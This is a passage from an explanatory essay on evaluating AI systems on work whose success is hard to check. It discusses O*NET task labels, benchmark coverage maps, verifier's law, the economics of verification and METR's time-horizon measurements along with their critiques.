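- Writing up climate studies has a probability of 0.67, which Acemoglu himself thinks is too high.

These numbers are the model's confidence in the label. A probability of 0.67 does not mean that someone could check two thirds of a climate report. It also doesn't mean that an AI system would write a good report 67% of the time, because the model had no data on AI systems' attempts at any task.

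### What a task description leaves out

The climate example shows how little we can tell about work from the verb that describes it. Writing up a study includes copying figures correctly from the data, which a colleague can check in an afternoon. It also includes deciding what the figures mean and which doubts to mention, and a reader may not find out for decades whether the writer got that right. The verb "write" covers both of these tasks, as well as writing a receipt, where there is hardly anything to dispute.

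The 0.098 for credit interviews may be too low, at least for part of the work. Much of an interview consists of collecting facts such as income and existing debts, which documents can confirm. Lenders also find out which borrowers repay, so they have better records of outcomes than most businesses do, but they don't see whether the applicants they turned away would have repaid. The 0.098 is a single probability that covers the facts, the lending decision and the missing outcomes.

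Even with service records, success is not always easy to observe. A supervisor can see at a glance whether an entry exists and has the right date, but an entry for a brake inspection that never took place looks just like a true one. Success is therefore harder to observe if it means an accurate record rather than just a complete one.

Many O\*NET task descriptions combine several kinds of work. One of the lawyers' tasks is to prepare, draft and review legal documents, including wills, deeds and contracts. A land registry will quickly reject a deed with a missing signature, whereas an ambiguous clause in a will may cause no trouble until the client dies. The booking company has the same problem with its maintenance work, because O\*NET's entry for software developers puts correcting errors, adapting programs to new hardware and improving performance into one task. That task covers both the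 leap-year bug and the decision to rebuild a slow database, so the company can't use one label for both.

There is no ground truth for the labels either. Someone judged each of the 500 training tasks easy or hard, and the model learned to predict those judgements. Testing it on more hand-labelled tasks would show how well it imitates the labeller, but not whether the labeller was right. Sorting tasks by how easy they are to learn is therefore itself a hard-to-learn task in Acemoglu's sense. Having several people label the same tasks independently would at least show which labels depend on who assigns them.

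How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. If only half of the exposed work were easy, instead of 73%, Acemoglu's forecast would fall from 0.53% to about 0.42%, which wouldn't change his overall message. But a company deciding whether to trust an AI system with design reviews needs the right label for design reviews, and errors cancelling out elsewhere don't help it.

Ratings also go out of date. The instructions for the exposure ratings told annotators to consider models in the GPT-3.5 family, which the best systems surpassed long ago. The suitability rubric scored tasks lower if they required long chains of reasoning, many of which current models handle well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that the rubric would need updating as machine learning improved.

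Animal scientists and archaeologists were near the bottom of the 2018 suitability ranking, but Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found the highest exposure in management, science and technical occupations. He scored about 19,000 tasks on how much performance varies, how much the work relies on knowledge people can't put into words, how much data exists, and what current algorithms lack. The two rankings use different criteria, so we can't attribute the whole difference to seven years of progress.

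Whether anyone can observe success should change more slowly, because it depends mainly on the work and on what people record. It can still change suddenly if a company starts recording outcomes, such as clicks on a button. Acemoglu classified only exposed tasks, so his 72.6% applies only to the work that AI seemed able to affect in 2023. The easy share could rise or fall as AI becomes useful for more tasks.

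Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing AI systems on the tasks instead of rating the descriptions. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are doing this with over 3,000 text-based tasks derived from O\*NET, and have collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers in the relevant jobs. These evaluations are much better evidence of what AI can do than ratings of one-line descriptions. They don't show which tasks are fuzzy, though, because a worker who reads an answer usually can't see what would happen if someone acted on it.

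### Finding the work that benchmarks miss

A list of tasks is also useful without any ratings of AI, because an evaluator can match existing tests to it and see which tasks no test covers. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. The benchmarks all test agents, which are AI systems that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser. The researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks and used a language model to match each test task to parts of O\*NET. Two people checked the matching on 90 examples, and agreement was around 90%.

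The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. The physical nature of other jobs doesn't fully explain this. Wang and colleagues estimated that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but management accounted for only 1.4% of the matched examples and law for 0.3%. They attribute the concentration to benchmark designers preferring areas where instructions are easy to write and success is easy to verify. The pattern fits that explanation, although AI developers also have commercial reasons to test programming, since they sell programming tools to other companies and use them themselves.

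In October 2026, Mercor, which sells expert-made data and tests, published a similar map, *A benchmark map of the US economy*. Mercor chose its 29 benchmarks because they resemble real work, require agents to act and are still difficult for the best models. Each benchmark also had to have at least 25 public tasks, except for Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, whose unpublished tasks the company could use. A language model tags each benchmark prompt with every O\*NET task that the prompt seems to match. An O\*NET task counts as covered if at least five prompts match it, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered.

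By that rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and 208 of 923 occupations, or 23%. The second percentage is higher because one covered task is enough for an occupation to count as covered. Covered occupations have between four and five covered tasks on average, while occupations in general have about twenty tasks. Shading on the map therefore doesn't mean that anyone has tested most of an occupation's tasks.

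Coverage varies greatly between fields. The benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupation. Within law, Mercor finds that the benchmarks cover lawyers' exposed tasks well but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. It also finds that tasks in occupations with larger wage bills are more likely to be covered.

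The company claims that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all. To get this figure, it combined the map with estimates, made with a language model, of how workers divide their time between tasks. The total includes hours spent cooking, driving or laying bricks, which count as uncovered because most of the benchmarks concern work at a computer. The 90% is therefore not a measure of how much office work is untested.

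The results also depend on which benchmarks Mercor chose. The company calls the results provisional and acknowledges that its list of 29 benchmarks is incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is. It limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers coverage in the fields with the most tests, such as software engineering. It also left out benchmarks that the best models have mastered, so a task may appear untested because AI systems already do it well.

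Mercor also has a business reason to find gaps. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, a post announcing that Mercor had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation, chief executive Foody (2026) described a playbook that starts with building public evaluations and ends with training models for customers. This incentive doesn't make the map wrong, and the academic study found the same concentration in computing with different benchmarks. But the incentive is a good reason to put more weight on the pattern than on the 90%, which depends heavily on which benchmarks Mercor included.

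Both maps have a more basic problem. They record whether a test exists for a task, but not whether it measures the difficult part, so coverage looks higher than it is. For instance, one of the lawyers' tasks in O\*NET is to analyse the probable outcomes of cases. Under Mercor's rule, five prompts asking for a summary of the relevant precedents might be enough to cover this task, even if no one compared a prediction with a verdict. Similarly, tests like the leap-year one could cover the software developers' combined task while leaving out all its fuzzy parts.

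Coverage may also become harder to improve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues pointed out that the most measurable tasks tend to suit machine learning best. If companies automate those tasks, a growing share of the work left to people will be work where performance is hard to assess. The researchers were thinking of how employers would judge and pay their staff, but evaluators looking for new tests would face the same difficulty.

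### A finer list for AI research

O\*NET is particularly unhelpful for AI research, which matters because many forecasts of rapid progress depend on when AI systems can do that research themselves. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first task is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) objects that this could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. A benchmark matched to that task would seem to cover most of the job.

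The article proposes a separate list of over sixty tasks, in six categories that follow the stages of research at a leading AI company. The category for running things, for example, includes watching a training run to catch problems as they appear, keeping large groups of computers working, and keeping a public service reliable. Epoch AI split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also tried to separate out decisions that call for research taste, such as whether to use a promising training method on a larger scale.

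The same rule would improve the booking company's list. The company would list fixing a bug that comes with a test separately from deciding whether to rebuild the database, because an AI system might do the first reliably years before the second. It could then see that its hundreds of bug tests all belong to one entry and that it has no tests for several others.

Epoch AI hopes that such a list will reduce what it calls streetlighting, or extrapolating from what is easiest to measure. When a benchmark score rises, the list would show which parts of the job the improvement affects. Researchers could also use it to sort records of how AI companies use their own systems, separating requests to write code for an experiment from requests to choose the next one.

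Each task on the list also has a rating from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work, and at 4, it completes most of the task while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. Like Acemoglu's 500 labels, they have no outcome to be checked against, though an AI company could test some of them by measuring how much time its researchers save.

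Treating the share of automated tasks as a measure of how close AI is to doing research alone would also be risky, because the few remaining tasks could delay all the others or turn out to be unnecessary. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings for each other, but AI systems might share results in some other way. If AI systems do research very differently from people, a list of tasks based on how people work today could miss most of what those systems do.

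## Why success can be hard to check

Tasks go untested for different reasons, which a map of untested tasks doesn't show. The booking company has no tests for design reviews or product decisions. It could get the reviews graded by paying senior engineers for more of their time, but no amount of their time would show whether it should have built the phone app.

Even when the goal is clear, success can be hard to check for several reasons. These reasons call for different tests, and more than one can apply to the same task.

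### Kinds of missing feedback

People sometimes disagree about what counts as success. Suppose the company asks an AI system to make its booking page friendlier. The designer takes this to mean warmer wording, while the head of sales wants fewer steps. More careful measurement won't settle which of them is right. A tester can write down one goal before the test and limit the claim to that goal, or ask both people to grade the page and report their scores separately so that readers can see any large disagreement.

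In other cases everyone agrees on the goal, but checking takes nearly as much work as the task. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) gives the example of translation, where a thorough checker more or less has to translate the text again. Another example is finding one number in a badly formatted table in each of a million PDFs. Nobody will open a million files to confirm the answers, but a tester could open 200 chosen at random. If ten answers are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, give or take three percentage points. This condition is the easiest to deal with because paying for more checking can solve it.

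Money is a less useful measure when the outcome arrives late. A forecast of next year's bookings can be checked clearly, but only after the year ends. The tester can use past cases instead, giving the system only what the company knew in 2024 and comparing its forecast with the actual 2025 bookings. This works only if the system did not learn the 2025 figures in training.

Waiting doesn't help if other causes affect the outcome much more than the work being tested. Suppose the company rewrites its email to former customers and bookings rise by 2%, but bookings often change by 10% from month to month. The rise is almost no evidence of whether the new email helped. The company could send the old version to a random half of the customers and compare the two halves, since the weather and the competition would affect both alike. This method requires many comparable cases.

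One-off decisions are hard to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. For example, a company that sells itself to a competitor can't find out how it would have done if it hadn't. If an AI system advised the company to sell, a tester can still check whether the advice got the facts right and considered the obvious alternatives. If the advice included predictions, such as how many customers would leave after the sale, the tester can later check some of those too. But these checks can't establish that selling was the right decision.

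Success can also depend on local knowledge that nobody has written down. An outside expert may approve a design without knowing that the booking company never changes its payment code in December. Cunningham (2023), in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, describes a similar problem on Facebook's marketplace, which prohibits gun sales. Sellers began listing gun cases, with the case understood to mean a gun. A moderator who didn't know this convention would have seen an ordinary listing. Cunningham suggests telling raters about a message's context and audience, or choosing raters who know the community. The booking company can have its own engineers grade the designs. It could also give the AI system the local rules, but that would make the test easier than the real job, where the system would have to discover them.

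Sometimes the grader lacks the skill to judge the work. A manager who can't program can see that a web page loads but not that it has a security flaw. The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* mentions structural calculations that seem fine even though the building will collapse in the first storm. A tester can hire a better grader or use problems that a better grader has already solved. If no one available is skilled enough, the tester can check only the parts that someone understands and any predictions that follow from the work.

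Finally, a check can be possible but too dangerous to do. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on patients is very informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not show what the drug does in a body. A developer training an AI system to make money can start with a virtual trading account and move gradually to a real one. Researchers cannot safely test a plan to align a superhuman AI (make it do what people intend) by deploying the system and waiting to see whether a catastrophe follows. They can observe results on weaker systems, but they disagree about how much those results show.

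The same note suggests that a company could measure some fuzzy work, such as a document on company culture, by its effect on profit. This is unlikely to help with a single document, because so many other things affect profit that the document's effect would be hard to isolate.

The economist Robin Hanson gives a longer list of what makes academic work easier to judge in *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths*. Much of it matches the conditions above. Faster feedback removes delay, easier replication deals with one-off events, identifiable causes deal with noise, and less dependence on values means fewer disputes about the goal. He also includes three problems that evaluators could easily overlook: the world may change, so that advice that worked last year fails this year; funders and researchers may want to believe a particular answer; and sources may have a reason to deceive. Collecting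 more outcomes of the same kind won't fix the last two, which require a grader with no stake in the result or evidence from someone else.

### Facts in the work and facts outside it

Whichever condition applies, the tester has to know what the answer depends on. Cunningham's 2023 note separates internal properties of a message, which depend only on its content (such as whether a joke is funny), from external properties, which depend on some outside fact (such as whether a claim is true). *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) restates the distinction in terms of ground truth, which is human judgement for internal properties and the state of the world for external ones. External properties therefore take more effort to check.

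A grader can tell from the text of a design review whether it is clear and whether it mentions the risk of losing customer records. But the grader can't determine by rereading it whether the new database will cope with three more years of growth, because that depends on the database and the customers.

Human judgement isn't perfectly consistent, even about internal properties. Cunningham points out that raters disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings, so even an ideal classifier could not match them every time. A tester can measure this inconsistency by having people grade some of the work twice.

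How hard an answer is to check depends less on what settles the question than Cunningham's restatement implies. He lists the soundness of a human-written proof among the things that are hard to verify, although everything that decides it is on the page. Whether a shop is open today is a fact about the world, but anyone can check it with a phone call. An evaluator should therefore consider separately what would settle a question and how hard it would be to find out.

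Cunningham also recommends splitting a difficult check into a checklist. For example, someone could check a tax return rule by rule, a legal memo citation by citation, and a hospital's infection prevention plan protocol by protocol. This is a good way to make the internal part of a check easier. But a plan that follows every protocol may still fail to prevent infections, and the hospital could only learn that from its infection records.

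### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei has proposed a rule that connects checking to progress in AI. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. Other tasks are the reverse, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. According to his "verifier's law", a task becomes easier to train AI on in proportion to how easily solutions can be checked, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

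1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Someone can verify a solution within seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through verification at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

One problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. A program can quickly check whether the small hexagons overlap and measure the outer one. It can do this for many arrangements at once, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. Google's AlphaEvolve works on problems like this using what Wei calls a very clever form of guess-and-check. He notes that it only has to solve the problem it is given, so its success on one packing problem need not carry over to others.

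Wei's example of a task that is hard to verify is proposing a new diet. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to learn whether this is good for people in general. The task therefore lacks the second property. It may also lack the fourth, because participants' health depends on much besides what they eat. An AI system could suggest thousands of diets in an hour without getting any feedback on which are healthy.

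Translation is harder to explain with Wei's claim. Checking a translation takes almost as much work as producing one, yet AI systems translate common languages well because they could learn from an enormous number of human translations. Protein folding is only a partial exception because laboratories had already made the expensive measurements before AlphaFold's training began. Wei allows for this, noting that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a set of tests in advance.

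His evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify, and AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include very few hard-to-verify tasks to compare with the easy ones, so we can't tell from them how much verifiability matters. The law is a good rule of thumb for where training is easiest, but the proportionality it states has not been measured.

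Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, makes a related claim about automation in *Verifiability*. He argues that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether someone could specify the steps, as in typing or bookkeeping, and that the best predictor now is whether an AI system can practise the task. Practice requires an environment that is resettable (the system can start again), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score each attempt).

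The leap-year bug meets all three requirements. A developer can restore the faulty code, run another attempt within seconds and score it with the tests. Choosing next year's product meets none of them, since the company can't repeat the year. Wei's list doesn't mention one-off decisions, so the need for a reset is a useful addition. Karpathy also leaves more room for ability in translation, since he says that ability at tasks that can't be verified has to come from generalisation or from weaker means such as imitation.

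### Checking at work, in training and in a test

Both claims are about training, but people also call a task verifiable when an AI system can check its own progress as it works, or when an evaluator can grade a small number of attempts. A task can be verifiable in one of these senses but not in another.

| Task | Can the system check its own progress? | Can a training process score millions of attempts? | Can an evaluator grade a few dozen? |
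|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the leap-year bug | Yes, by running the tests | Yes | Yes |
| Solving a maths problem when only the developer has the answer | Only partly | Yes | Yes |
| Restoring the booking service after a crash | Yes, by seeing whether it works again | Only in a good simulation | Yes, by staging crashes |
| Reviewing a design | Only partly | Not with expert graders | Yes, for problems an expert can see |
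| Deciding what to build next | No | No | Only parts of the reasoning |

A system that can check its work as it goes can recover from mistakes. *LLM's Verification Problem* connects rapid progress in coding, mathematics and web search to agents that produce something, check it and try again. A system that fixes bugs well by running tests after each change may do much worse on design reviews, where it has no such tests to run. To measure how much a system depends on this feedback, an evaluator can give it the same bugs to fix with and without access to the tests.

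Tasks that are slow to grade are hard to train on because training takes so many attempts. If grading one design review takes an afternoon, one engineer working 250 afternoons a year would need about 4,000 years to grade a million, but only six working weeks to grade thirty. The company can therefore test a system on a fuzzy task like design review, even though nobody could train one with a million expert grades.

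*three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) provides a small example. Twelve models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each made three attempts to write code that reproduces an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In that experiment, a small neural network classifies the digit in an image from only six pixels. Two programs take turns revealing the pixels, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong one. Each attempt at the code received a score for how many of 14 requirements it met.

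When attempts were graded only as correct or incorrect, almost all of those before GPT-5 failed. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6. Partial scores showed earlier progress, with models meeting more of the requirements from GPT-3.5 onwards. The post argues that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because the attempts were so bad that a check could hardly tell them apart. Once models began to produce partial solutions, the same requirements could distinguish better attempts from worse ones. So whether a task looks verifiable depends partly on how good the current attempts are.

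This is a good argument for partial credit, but it comes from one task with a published original to compare against. Judging a new research idea would be much harder. Counting the requirements met can also exaggerate how useful an attempt is. Some attempts by o3 and GPT-4.1 looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. Such code could meet nearly every requirement and still run the wrong experiment. Evaluators should report both the partial score and whether the result works.

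### What checking costs

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the cost of checking at the centre of a theoretical model of the economy. For each task, the cost to verify is:

c = w × t / S

Here w is the expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome is known, and S is the expert's experience. The delay can be milliseconds for a compiler error or years for a venture capital investment. The delay adds to the cost even when nobody is actively checking, because someone has to answer for the work until any mistake comes to light. Experience lowers the cost because a good expert can anticipate some outcomes without waiting.

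Hiring a better expert doesn't always make checking cheaper. Suppose a junior engineer earns 50 an hour and has an experience score of 1, while a senior engineer earns 150 an hour and has a score of 2, so the senior needs half the time. If a check takes the junior t hours, it costs 50t with the junior and 75t with the senior.

In the model, checking is affordable if c is below a budget B, which represents the value of the task or the most anyone would pay to make it safe. Combining this with the cost of automation gives four zones:

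| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone, where companies have a reason to use AI systems whose work they can't afford to check. The researchers expect this zone to grow because more computing power makes automation cheaper, while verification still takes human time. Some of this is already happening in software, where, according to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, AI systems produce more code than any individual can realistically audit, and the code often ships anyway.

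Cunningham is more optimistic. He expects AI models to get better at verification and thinks they may become better at judging work than at producing it. Catalini and colleagues argue, in effect, that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI system it checks. How much AI checkers help probably depends on why feedback is missing. A fast, reliable checker would help a lot with proofs, citations and tax rules, where the answer is in documents somebody can consult. It would help much less with a venture capital investment, because reading faster doesn't make the outcome arrive sooner.

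The formula also leaves out several conditions that make success hard to check. It has no term for a disputed goal, and more experience doesn't necessarily make an outcome easier to judge when other causes affect it much more. If customers react to the friendlier booking page within a day, t is very small, but the designer and the head of sales still disagree about whether the page succeeded. The formula is most useful for tasks where the truth eventually becomes known and people agree on how to recognise it.

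Even for those tasks, evaluators may be able to test work that would take too much time or money to verify in full. Catalini and colleagues point out that someone who can judge one AI agent's output may have no time to judge the output of a hundred agents working at once. An evaluator can grade a random sample of that output and estimate how often the agents make mistakes. The sample won't catch a particular bad design before the company builds it, and it may miss rare but very serious errors.

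## Whether results on checkable tasks carry over to other work

The booking company can pay a senior engineer to grade thirty design reviews, but it can't grade every kind of work it might give an AI system. Sooner or later it has to predict how the system will do on work that nobody has tested. People usually base such predictions on scores from checkable tasks, and the case for doing so rests on three premises:

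1. Scores on very different benchmarks rise together, which suggests that they reflect a general capability.
2. One attribute of a task, such as how long it takes a person, captures how difficult the task is for an AI system.
3. The tested tasks resemble the work of interest.

If all three hold, an evaluator can measure the general capability on convenient tasks, then estimate the system's chance of success on an untested task from how long that task takes a person.

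### Why benchmark scores rise together

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. This works because a model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on the others, even in different subjects. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) offers two explanations for this pattern. AI companies may work on each subject separately, for instance by buying training data for each, so that each new model improves in all of them without a common cause. Or there may be an underlying general capability, a bit like IQ in people.

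If models improve through separate work on each subject, they should fall behind in subjects that the companies neglect, which probably include design reviews for small booking companies. A general capability would improve their work in those subjects too, and some evidence supports this explanation. Epoch AI tests models on puzzles from a game it has not named, and they have improved even though their developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. On MirrorCode, a benchmark in which models write large programs from scratch, they do nearly as well in languages with little training data as in popular ones.

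But a puzzle has a solution, and anyone can run a program. The benchmarks in such an index cover different subjects, but they all have to produce a score. Imagine a school that tests every subject by multiple choice. Marks in history and physics would rise together partly because some pupils are cleverer or work harder, and partly because some are good at multiple choice. In symbols:

score on benchmark j = aⱼ × G + bⱼ × V + noise

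G is general capability, and V is skill at tasks with a clear answer, such as the ability to try many solutions and keep the one that works. The weights a and b show how much G and V matter for that benchmark. If b is positive for every benchmark, a statistical analysis may find a single common factor that mixes G and V. To separate them, AI evaluators need tasks for which b is close to zero, just as the school would need to set some essays.

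Newer models tend to be better at most things, so performance on checkable tasks and on other work would correlate somewhat even if improving one did not improve the other. Comparing models released at about the same time would reduce this problem.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic's pace, warned that Anthropic's own index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up on that index, from 1.5 to 2.8 times, does not account for this possible overstatement.

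Benchmark scores tend to be correlated, so a company can reasonably expect a model that leads on ten benchmarks to do well on an eleventh. This correlation is much weaker evidence about how the model will do on work that can't be made into a benchmark.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Even if there is a general capability, an evaluator needs some way to tell how much of it a task requires. METR uses the time the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, ranging from picking out a file in a second or two to software projects that take many hours. The method has three steps:

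1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and the researchers take the average time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without usable human attempts, they estimated the time.
2. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores the results.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the system's success rate to the human time.

The curve has the form:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

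Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and turns zero into 50%. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero, so h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of two hours, and a β that puts its success rate at 80% on tasks a fifth as long. It then succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. This slope is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% one. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the system can be trusted with every job under two hours. It also doesn't measure how long the system itself takes.

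By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in 2025. The horizon of the leading models doubled about every 207 days.

The time people needed for a task predicted AI success well, explaining about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks. But the tasks ranged from one second to thirty hours, and over that range almost any measure of task size would predict success fairly well. An evaluator comparing a bug fix with a design review needs to know whether an AI is about as likely to succeed at one as the other when both take a person two hours.

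### Two hours of clean work and two hours of fuzzy work

Statisticians call a measure sufficient for some purpose if, once you know it, nothing else you could learn would help. Human time would be sufficient for difficulty if:

difficulty = f(human time) + noise

where the noise has nothing to do with any other feature of the task. A system would then have the same success rate on a clean two-hour task as on a fuzzy one. An evaluator could choose the most convenient tasks of each length, and the results would apply to all the others.

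Suppose instead that a system completes 70% of clean two-hour tasks and 30% of fuzzy ones. If 90% of the two-hour tasks in a test are clean, the system will succeed on 66% of them. If half of the company's two-hour jobs are fuzzy, it will succeed on only 50% of those. The test therefore overstates the system's horizon for this company, even though every task was measured correctly.

The function f doesn't have to be a straight line. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters a lot when reading a growth rate off a chart. Human time could still be sufficient, though, because an evaluator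 can convert it into difficulty.

Kwa and colleagues found more direct evidence by comparing each model's actual success rate on each task with the rate predicted from how long the task takes humans. If length alone determined difficulty, the differences would be random, but they had a correlation of 0.38 between models. A task that was harder than its length suggested for one model was often harder for others too, so something besides length was making those tasks difficult.

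The researchers labelled the tasks for 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes by itself, whether an early mistake is irreversible, whether the system has to search for information, and whether it lacks a way to check its answer along the way. For each additional factor that applied, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted.

This is fairly strong evidence that human time isn't sufficient. But the researchers also found similar progress over time on messier and less messy tasks. For tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

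For forecasting, a constant gap matters much less than a slower trend. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, a 2024 model with a horizon of 39 minutes. If horizons double every 218 days, models reach a horizon of one working month about 4.8 years after o1. This takes 0.6 years longer if the true horizon is half as long, and 4.8 years longer if horizons double half as fast. Someone who accepts that AI systems do worse on messy work can therefore still expect them to become good at it fairly soon.

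I am much more confident in that conclusion for moderately messy software tasks than for design reviews or product decisions. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If each additional factor lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points, going from 3.2 to 12 would lower it by about 70 points, which is impossible for any system that starts below 70%. The relationship therefore can't continue in a straight line, and nobody has measured how success rates change at those higher scores. All the tasks also had automatic scoring, so the comparison can't show how much worse systems do when no program can score the work.

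The estimate of 8 points per factor may be too high for other generations of models, since the researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the systems of the time. Messiness can also affect people and AI systems differently. In one experiment, the researchers gave files meaningless names and made the question less specific. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had called a report by a name that didn't quite match the file's, and o1 often searched for that name, found nothing and guessed.

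### Time horizons in late 2026

Models have improved so much that METR has struggled to find tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do most of it.

Evaluators need tasks that a system fails in order to find where it starts to fail. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advises against taking the number literally. Cotra notes that there are few very long tasks and that the time humans need for them is more often a guess. Lee adds that the intervals are so wide that the apparent acceleration in early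 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also argues that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers, and that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. The people in the sample were not typical, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities and they had about five years of relevant experience on average.

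This matters more for the time horizons themselves than for their doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could also be wrong, but this has not been tested.

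Witkin's criticism is therefore convincing about any single model's horizon, but less convincing about the rate of progress on this kind of task. Neither reanalysis provides evidence about tasks that METR didn't include.

METR has started to include some tasks of the kind needed to separate G from V. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These two tasks aren't enough to estimate either G or V.

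### Describing a task by more than its length

If the time a person needs for a task leaves out something important about its difficulty, evaluators could also record what that time costs, what somebody would pay for the result, how long the task takes when colleagues have to reply, and how much help the AI system got from a person. They can then see which attributes predict success. Tasks where the predictions are wrong are especially useful, because they may point to an attribute that nobody has recorded.

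Some plausible attributes are poor predictors of how hard a task is for AI. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark, contains about 1,400 freelance software jobs with the prices clients paid, and price was only loosely related to difficulty. A client may pay well for an easy fix to a shop that is losing sales.

A longer list of attributes also has drawbacks. Most people know roughly how long jobs take, so they can notice if a test contains no jobs longer than a day. Few people could tell from eight numbers per task whether a test covers the work they do. With only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, an analyst trying to estimate the effects of eight attributes would mostly be fitting noise.

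A single replacement could be the combined cost of the people and the AI used to complete a task. If an engineer earning $100 an hour spends half an hour on a bug and uses $20 worth of AI, the cost is $70. People can work as they normally do under this measure, which helps because many programmers no longer want to do long tasks without AI. It also works for tasks that involve several people, and it gives a senior engineer's hour more weight than a junior's.

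AI used to be a small part of the cost. In the 2025 study, more than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer on about $144 an hour would have cost. At OpenAI in October 2026, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. That is about twice what the $144-an-hour engineer would earn in eight hours, although OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. At list prices, a measure that counts only human time would leave out most of the total cost.

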